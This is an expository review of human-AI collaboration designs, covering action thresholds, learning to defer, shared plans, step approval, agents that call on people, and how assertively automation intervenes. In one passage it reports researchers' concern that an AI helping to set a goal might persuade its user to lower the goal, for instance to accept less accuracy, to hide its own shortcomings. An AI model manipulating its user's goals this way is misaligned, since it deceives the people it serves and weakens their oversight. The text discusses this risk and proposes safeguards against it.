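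This fits the finding that pairs of people and computers often do worse than the better of the two alone. The finding isn't proof, because people might do badly for other reasons, such as boredom, which a better representation would not fix. Wilson and colleagues also point out that people rarely understand one another completely. They usually reach a partial understanding that is good enough for the job, and keep repairing it. A shared model of a delivery round can likewise leave out nearly everything about the world.

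### Could the dispatcher just talk to the computer?

One objection is that language models have made special interfaces unnecessary. The dispatcher could tell a model, "Not the school this morning, they've got exams", and get a new route in seconds. She wouldn't have to learn what a constraint is, which would remove one of the main obstacles that worried Liu and colleagues.

For a single trip, this is probably the best arrangement, because she can look at the route and see whether it suits her. It becomes a problem when her remark also has to apply to later decisions. She could have meant no visits this morning, no visits on any morning this week, or no power cuts during exams. All three give the same route today, so she can't tell from the route which one the computer is using. If it is using a permanent ban on morning visits, the van may drive an extra 4 km on every similar round for years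 without anyone remembering why.

A written constraint with a reason and an end date avoids this. The language model can write it, and the dispatcher only has to check it. People can then change the shared model through conversation, and a solver can guarantee that every later route obeys the constraint, however long ago the conversation took place. The hardware store example also supports combining conversation with a shared model, because the customers talked constantly while holding the bolts.

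The Greenfields trial shows how much can go unnoticed in conversation alone. If the agent had shown a table of the four analytical choices, with the estimated gain under each option, an analyst could have taken it to the board and asked what it meant by productivity. This is a guess, because the trial didn't test such a table. A fair test would give dispatchers the same language model with and without a visible list of constraints, and count the bad routes a month later.

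### Models that are too complicated to read

A firm with 200 vans might have tens of thousands of constraints, and no dispatcher will read them all. Vicente and Rasmussen cite the control theory principle that a complex system needs a complex controller. Designers can shift the complexity among themselves, the machine and the operator, but they can't remove it.

People seldom need the whole model at once. If the dispatcher asks why a van is passing the school without stopping, she needs only the two or three constraints that rule out the stop. When her own constraints conflict, she needs to see the few that are in conflict. Something like this could have helped Liu and colleagues' participants after they had locked all 12 customers. Model reconciliation similarly selects the relevant parts of a model, and the five levels let an operator examine the plant in more or less detail while keeping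 track of its purpose.

Explaining a result is harder when there are no constraints to select. If a neural network predicts the driving times, it does so using millions of numbers that mean nothing individually. Designers can add a simpler description of what the network does, but it is bound to be wrong in some cases, possibly including the unusual one that somebody asked about.

A sensible compromise is to keep the goals and limits readable and let the network supply only the estimates. The dispatcher needs to know whether the planner may send an electrician out for eleven hours without a break. She can compare the network's predictions with actual drive times, so she doesn't need to know how it predicts a 12-minute drive. This compromise works less well if the network's judgement can't be separated into goals and estimates, as when it rates one kitchen design above another.

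Simplifying also has dangers for people. Licklider and Taylor found it "frightening" how early and drastically people simplify, even when the stakes are high. After seeing a tidy diagram with six boxes, everyone in a meeting may forget whatever didn't fit into a box.

### Who decides what to leave out?

Every model leaves things out, and the designer usually decides what to omit before any user sees it. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) describes this choice in displays for pilots. A display that helps a pilot avoid a mountain has to show the few seconds an aircraft takes to start climbing, but it can leave out fuel for the rest of the trip, which the pilot doesn't need to think about at that moment. A display for planning a whole flight can ignore those seconds, but has to cover matters such as arrival times.

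Other omissions favour some people over others. The solver in Liu and colleagues' tool minimised only distance, so when they also asked people to share the work equally among the trucks, people had to move customers between trucks themselves. A dispatcher who didn't care about equal workloads could have skipped this step, and the electricians would have had no way to balance the workloads themselves.

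Fischer and Reeves would put the owner of the problem in charge, but a delivery round has several plausible owners. The firm pays for the fuel, the electricians do the driving, and the customers wait at home. It would be more practical to let all of them read the objective and propose changes to it than to let them all edit the model, which would be chaotic. The dispatcher or her manager could then explain any refusals.

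A model can also have room for information that it can't represent formally. Fischer and Reeves recommend "semi-formal" systems, which store some information only for people to read. A dispatcher could attach a note that the school's caretaker is deaf and won't hear the bell, even if the planner can't use it. If dispatchers keep rejecting routes for reasons that appear only in the notes, the designers know what to add to the model next.

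This relies on somebody being in a position to notice the gap. At the chemical plant, a display might show every flow, pressure and balance correctly but leave out the wind direction. The operator could understand the whole model and still not see that venting the tank would send fumes over the village. The villagers would probably have spotted the omission straight away if anybody had shown them the design.

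## How should control pass between person and computer?

Even if the operator and the computer shared a perfect model of the chemical plant, they would still have to settle which acts next. When the pressure starts to drop, the computer could close a valve, suggest closing it, ask a question, or wait for an order. In a mixed-initiative design, either may take the next step, ask a question, or hand over control, so designers need a rule for when each of these actions should happen.

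### When should the computer act without asking?

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, proposed such a rule and built it into LookOut, an experimental assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them related to the calendar. If the probability was high enough, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct.

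The rule compares what the user can expect from action and from inaction. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action. Let *b* be how much better a wanted action is than doing nothing, and *c* how much worse an unwanted action is than doing nothing. Acting is worthwhile if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

*pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*

Rearranged, that is

*p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*)

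If a wanted action gains 1, an unwanted one loses 4 and doing nothing scores 0, the confidence threshold for acting is 4/(1 + 4), or 0.8. A computer that is 90% sure the action is wanted should act, for an expected gain of 0.5, but at 70% it should not, because it would lose 0.5 on average.

The threshold depends on the circumstances. A calendar that pops up unasked is more annoying to someone who is concentrating on another task. If that raises the harm from 4 to 9, the threshold rises to 0.9. Doing nothing can also cause harm. Suppose that failing to close a valve at the plant when the operator wants it closed would cause a harm of 11. Closing it is then 12 better than doing nothing, and the threshold falls to 4/16, or 0.25. A computer that waited until it was nearly certain would be a poor choice in an emergency.

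The computer can also ask. Say that a question costs the user 0.2 in lost time and concentration, and that the user answers it correctly. Asking is then worth *p* − 0.2 on average, because the computer acts only if the user wants it to. Acting without asking is worth *p* − 4(1 − *p*). Comparing these with doing nothing gives two thresholds:

| Probability that the user wants the action | Best choice |
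|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Do nothing |
| 0.2 to 0.95 | Ask |
| Above 0.95 | Act |

The option of asking raises the threshold for acting alone from 0.8 to 0.95. If the penalty for asking were greater than 0.8, asking would never be worthwhile, and the single threshold of 0.8 would apply again.

LookOut could also do less when it was unsure. If it couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week. Horvitz measured how long several users read a message before they opened the calendar. They took longer over longer messages, and he used this to time LookOut's offers. The paper reports no controlled test of whether the thresholds made users better off.

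The rule relies on accurate probabilities, especially when mistakes are very harmful. If an unwanted action loses 999 points and a wanted one gains 1, the threshold is 0.999. A computer that assigns a probability of 99.9% but is right only 95% of the time will lose 49 points on average each time it acts. Somebody also has to choose these values. LookOut's users could set their own, but an operator's values for venting a tank might leave out harm to the village. The rule also assumes that people already know whether they want the action, which they may not if they form their goals only as they compare alternatives.

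A computer that will face many decisions has more reason to ask questions. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner for robots that do a series of tasks with a person. The robot can ask the person to teach it a skill, state a preference or help. Choosing among these requests is like deciding where to build warehouses, because each warehouse costs money to open but can then serve many customers. If a question carries a penalty of 0.2 and settles ten decisions, the penalty is only 0.02 per decision. In simulations and tests with a physical robot, the planner significantly reduced the person's share of the work, and the robot still completed its tasks.

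### Passing on the cases that a person handles better

LookOut had to guess what its user wanted. In other work, such as diagnosis, everyone wants the right answer, and what matters is who is more likely to get it. Engineers can train a model to decide some cases itself and pass the rest to a person, a method called learning to defer. During training, they try to make this total as small as possible:

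computer's mistakes on the cases it keeps + person's mistakes on the cases it passes on + cost of the person's time

This is different from passing on every case the computer finds difficult, because the person may find those cases even more difficult. Suppose a computer and a doctor each classify 1,000 heart recordings, of which 200 have a lot of background noise:

| | Right on 800 clear recordings | Right on 200 noisy ones | Total right |
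|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 95% | 60% | 880 |
| Doctor alone | 90% | 80% | 880 |
| Computer passes on the noisy ones | 95% | 80% | 920 |

The doctor and the computer together do better than either alone, and the doctor listens to only a fifth of the recordings. If the doctor got only half of the noisy recordings right, the computer should judge them itself, even though it often gets them wrong.

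The training depends on records of the doctor's past performance, but her performance may change. Once she hears only noisy recordings, she may tire more quickly or become less familiar with how an ordinary heart sounds, much as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators. If her accuracy on them fell from 80% to 50%, the total would drop to 860, which is worse than the computer alone. A new doctor with different strengths would need a different division of the work.

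She also has no say over the cases the computer keeps. In this example, it gets 40 of the clear recordings wrong, and she never hears them.

The method needs right answers to learn from, which open-ended work often lacks. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Magentic-UI* in deciding when an AI agent should interrupt its user. In classification, engineers can check whether the person would have done better than the model. Nobody had a comparable record of the right moments to interrupt someone booking a trip, so the researchers chose a rule by informally trying out the system.

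### Dividing the work by kind of task

A company can decide in advance who handles each kind of task, which avoids estimating probabilities for every case. Marx and colleagues base the choice on four features of a task: whether it is routine, how serious a mistake would be, how clear the goal is, and how wide the range of solutions is. They also consider whether the company has the necessary knowledge in a form its AI system can use. The company then puts a person or the system in charge, or has the two share the work. It can also give deciding, carrying out the decision and checking it to different parties.

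Their two manufacturing examples come out like this:

| | Inspecting paint on a familiar car part | Inspecting paint on a new car part | Choosing a factory site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine? | Yes | No | No |
| Consequences of a mistake | Forgiving | Forgiving | Unforgiving |
| Goal | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| Range of solutions | Accept or reject | Accept or reject | Wide |
| Who does it | The system | The system, and a person checks | People and the system together |

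When a new part arrives, the system should detect that its knowledge doesn't cover the part, take a smaller role and request specific help. The inspector's corrections can then become training examples. An engineer could also give the system a general definition of flaws, such as one that includes scratches and missing paint.

The system can do more to help choose the factory's site if managers have written down how they choose sites. Marx and colleagues would still leave people to deal with everyone with an interest in the decision, because this requires a feel for social norms.

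A scheme like this is easy to explain and takes little time from day to day. But it is a proposal that hasn't been tested with users, and it doesn't specify what to do when the features favour different choices. The four features also leave out urgency. The leak at the chemical plant is unfamiliar and dangerous, which favours giving the operator control, but the pressure may be changing too fast for her to respond.

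The handover also depends on the system detecting that something is new. If it misidentifies a new metallic finish as an old one, it will continue inspecting without handing control to a person.

Workers may disagree with how the company divides the work, or with one another. For *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) collected almost 1,000 survey responses about 100 tasks. Each person considered one task and chose between no AI, a person in the lead, AI in the lead and full automation. The average answer did not favour full automation for any task, and the most popular choice was for a person to lead with help from AI. People's willingness to delegate depended more on their trust in the AI than on the task's difficulty, its risk or their own motivation.

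But people often disagreed about the same task. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.06 when they imagined doing the task themselves and 0.17 when they imagined giving it to someone else. The survey is older than ChatGPT, so the average preferences may have changed. The disagreement is still a problem for any scheme that decides who has control based only on the task, because some people may most enjoy the tasks that others find a chore.

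### Working out the goal together

A company can't classify a task by its goal if nobody has worked out the goal yet. In *Problem Solving Through Human-AI Preference-Based Cooperation*, Dutta, Kaufman and colleagues (2024) propose that an expert and an AI system work together to develop both the solution and the objective. Three of them later co-wrote *The Boundaries of Automation*, which cites this framework in its discussion of target emergence.

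Their example is a program that simulates a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. The work goes as follows:

1. The user gives a rough description of the program.
2. The system writes two specifications in ordinary language. The user picks the better one and can edit it.
3. A language model turns the user's choice and edits into a list of preferences, and the system writes new specifications until the user accepts one.
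4. The system draws four diagrams of how the parts of the program could fit together. A language model compares them in a knockout tournament, using the specification and the list of preferences.
5. The system writes a program from each of the two finalists. The user runs both, chooses the better one and explains what is still wrong, and the cycle starts again.

Throughout, the system keeps an estimate of what the user values, and revises both that estimate and the program. The user can also change a sentence in the specification or a box in the diagram without reading all the code, much as an operator can move between the levels of a well-designed control-room display.

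To test the idea, 14 doctoral students in language technology compared user conversations with this system to those with GPT-4 Turbo. Twelve thought the new system captured the user's initial preferences better, and 11 thought it adapted better when those preferences changed.

This is weak evidence. The students read other people's conversations about a single task and didn't use the system themselves. GPT-4 Turbo is also several generations old. Dutta and colleagues built only part of their design, used prompted language models to imitate the rest, and don't claim that the example is rigorous.

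They worry that an AI system that helps set the goal could also change it. For example, a system that can't make the pendulum swing accurately might persuade the user that accuracy doesn't matter much. They suggest that a second AI agent could alert the user to any change in the goal that the first had not clearly announced. If the user's preferences and the system's conflict, the user's should take priority. This rule would protect a user who already has a preference, but the analysts in the Greenfields trial usually had none when the agent gave its view.

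A system can also misread a preference without any attempt to influence it. *ParetoChat* (2026) describes a tool that lets people explore trade-offs by conversation. One user wanted the shortest possible delivery delay and kept asking the tool to reduce it further. The tool instead gave delay more weight in a sum that included other aims, so it could still accept some delay in exchange for progress on those. The tool does keep a history of the solutions it has tried, which is useful because earlier experiments found that people often return to options they had rejected.

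Asking is harder when a person's wishes can't all be met. *AcCoRD* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, includes users who have a firm requirement they haven't mentioned, users who would give up some of their wishes, and users who want something unavailable, such as a colour that is out of stock. An agent that only follows the first instruction will fail some of these tests, because it has to find out both what the user wants and what they would accept instead.

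### Editing the plan

An AI agent may work for hours, so correcting its plan takes less work than correcting its results. Mozannar and colleagues built Magentic-UI, an experimental agent from Microsoft that can browse the web and run code, to study how people and agents might work together. If a request is unclear, the agent asks about it. It then lists the steps it intends to take, and the user can edit the list before accepting it. In one example, a user wants a charger for a Surface laptop and the agent plans to look on Amazon. The user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger, and changes that step.

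The user can take over the browser at any time and then hand it back. The agent may ask the user to clarify the task, but it should ask for help only after trying and failing to do the work itself.

A plan written in advance can't account for what the agent will find along the way. Cocoa, a tool for scientific researchers (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), therefore alternates between planning and doing. The plan is in a shared document, where the researcher can edit each step and assign it to themselves or the agent. After each step, the researcher can correct the results and change the rest of the plan.

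In a laboratory study, 16 researchers used Cocoa and an ordinary chat version of the same kind of agent, for about 25 minutes each. They typically rated how easily they could steer the agent at 4 out of 5 with Cocoa and 3 with the chat version. They rated the two about equally easy to use and useful. With Cocoa, they spent 34% of the session just reading the agent's output and 15% working on it, compared with 54% and 3% with the chat version.

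The researchers edited 28 of the 86 steps in the plans and reassigned 15. The agent had left some of the higher-level steps to the researchers, but most researchers gave these to the agent too, and one explained that there wasn't much time.

Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, including strategic decisions, close reading, and working out what was new about their research. One usually kept the last step because "no one has [done it] before so I don't trust the agent".

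The seven had volunteered to continue, so they may have liked Cocoa more than the others did. Still, the change suggests that people use their control more when they care about the result and have time to think. Feng and colleagues measured what it was like to use Cocoa, not the quality of the research, so the study doesn't show whether that control led to better work. The researchers may have left the 58 steps unedited because they judged them to be good, or because they barely read them.

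### Approving one step at a time

Someone who has accepted a plan may still want to approve its riskier steps. Magentic-UI sorts actions by whether the user could undo them. It always requires approval before uploading a file, which is irreversible, and never requires it before scrolling down a page. Clicking a button may or may not be reversible, so a language model decides for each click whether to require approval.

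Asking for approval only before irreversible actions saves the user a lot of time. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions, 20 of them irreversible, and the user needs ten seconds to consider each request. Approving every action would take about 83 minutes, while approving only the irreversible ones would take just over three.

Sorting the actions should also reduce approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because nearly all of them are harmless. If one of the 500 actions is an irreversible mistake, the user has to notice it among 20 requests instead of 500. But if the language model wrongly classes a dangerous click as safe, the user won't get a chance to stop it.

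Agents also tend to ask for permission late. An agent might ask to pay for a shuttle seat thirty steps after picking the wrong day. If the request shows only the price, the user will probably approve it. A better request would show the date, the pick-up point and the other shuttles available. Even then, if the user refuses the payment, the user or the agent still has to find a better shuttle.

### When the agent calls on the person

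In most of these designs, the person supervises the agent. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles. The agent runs the project and calls on the person, much as it would call on a search engine, when it lacks an ability the person has, such as judging taste, when it lacks information the person has, or when a decision needs the person's authority. Tang and colleagues think human-AI pairs may do worse than a good AI system alone because the person usually has to manage the work.

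In a test of this idea, 16 people planned trips and 16 outlined stories. Everyone worked once with an agent that could call on them and once with a standard chat assistant based on the same model, GPT-4o. The travel plans were 87% correct with the agent in charge and 73% with the chat assistant. Independent raters compared the stories in pairs, and those from the agent-led sessions won 61% of the time, against 37% for the others. The writers also reported about a fifth less mental effort with the agent. The drop in effort for the trip planners was not statistically significant.

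The improvements are large, but their cause is uncertain. When the agent called on people, it also guided them step by step, encouraged them and used a friendlier tone, any of which might have helped. Nobody tested GPT-4o alone, so the study can't show that the people added anything. Each session lasted only 15 minutes.

Some participants felt "carried along". They could answer the agent's questions, but the agent decided which questions to ask. At the chemical plant, an agent might ask the operator whether a pump feels warm and then vent the tank without consulting her. Tang and colleagues suggest adding checkpoints where people can take more control.

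### How forcefully should a computer step in?

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers 14 rules of thumb for designers, one of which ranks a machine's options from least to most assertive. The machine can do nothing, display information, highlight part of it, recommend something, interrupt, block the person's work until a condition is met, or take over. Designers should choose the least assertive option that works. At the plant, the computer could highlight the 5 litres a minute that are unaccounted for before it recommends a diagnosis, so that the operator has a chance to form her own view first.

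Another rule is that people must be able to take full control. Jalaeian and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. A related rule is that people must have enough time to step in.

Always deferring to the person can be dangerous too. Some fighter jets automatically climb to avoid the ground if the pilot has blacked out, and those pilots would die if a rule stopped the automation from taking over. It would be safer to let the machine take over in a few situations that people have agreed on beforehand, and to show clearly when it has done so. This fits another of the rules, that a display should always show the machine's current mode and what would change it.

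The hardest rule to follow is probably that a display should reveal when the machine has misinterpreted its surroundings, even if the machine can't detect the error. If mud covers a self-driving car's sensor, the car may register obstacles on an empty road. Its designers could show the camera's picture beside the car's interpretation so a passenger can see the mud. Jalaeian and colleagues drew their rules from 120 articles and revised them after feedback from two groups of practitioners, one of eight and one of thirteen. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested how well the rules work in practice.

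### What each design asks of the person

The designs need different things from people and give them different amounts of power in return:

| Design | What the person needs to know | When it takes their time | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for acting | Whether they want the action | When the computer asks, or guesses wrong | Whether the action happens or stands |
| Learning to defer | How to decide the cases they receive | At every case passed on | Only those cases |
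| Allocation by task | How to do or check their share | During that share | Only that share, unless they also set the allocation |
| Working out the goal together | Which draft is better, and preferably why | In every round | The goal and the result |
| Shared plan | How the job should go | Before the work and between steps | Any step, and who does it |
| Approval of steps | Whether a step is safe and sensible | At each risky step | Whether that step happens |
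| Agent calls on the person | The answer to the agent's question | When the agent calls | Whatever the agent asks about |

The designs that give people the most power over the result also take the most time. An organisation that offers its staff a shared plan but no time to read it will end up with something closer to approval of steps. The researchers who took part in the laboratory study of Cocoa could have kept the important steps for themselves, but they were short of time and delegated most of them.

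A company can combine several designs. The plant's operator can't edit a plan while the pressure is changing, but she, the engineers and the villagers could edit one when the plant is running normally. During a leak, whenever the probability passes the threshold, the computer might close valves that it can easily reopen, but ask the operator before venting anything.

They would also have to decide what the computer should do if the operator doesn't answer. When LookOut's user ignored a question, its animated assistant waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. That works for a calendar because the user can make the appointment later. At the plant, the tank may burst if the computer does nothing, and venting it may harm the village, so the people who would live with the consequences should choose the default before the operator ever leaves the room.
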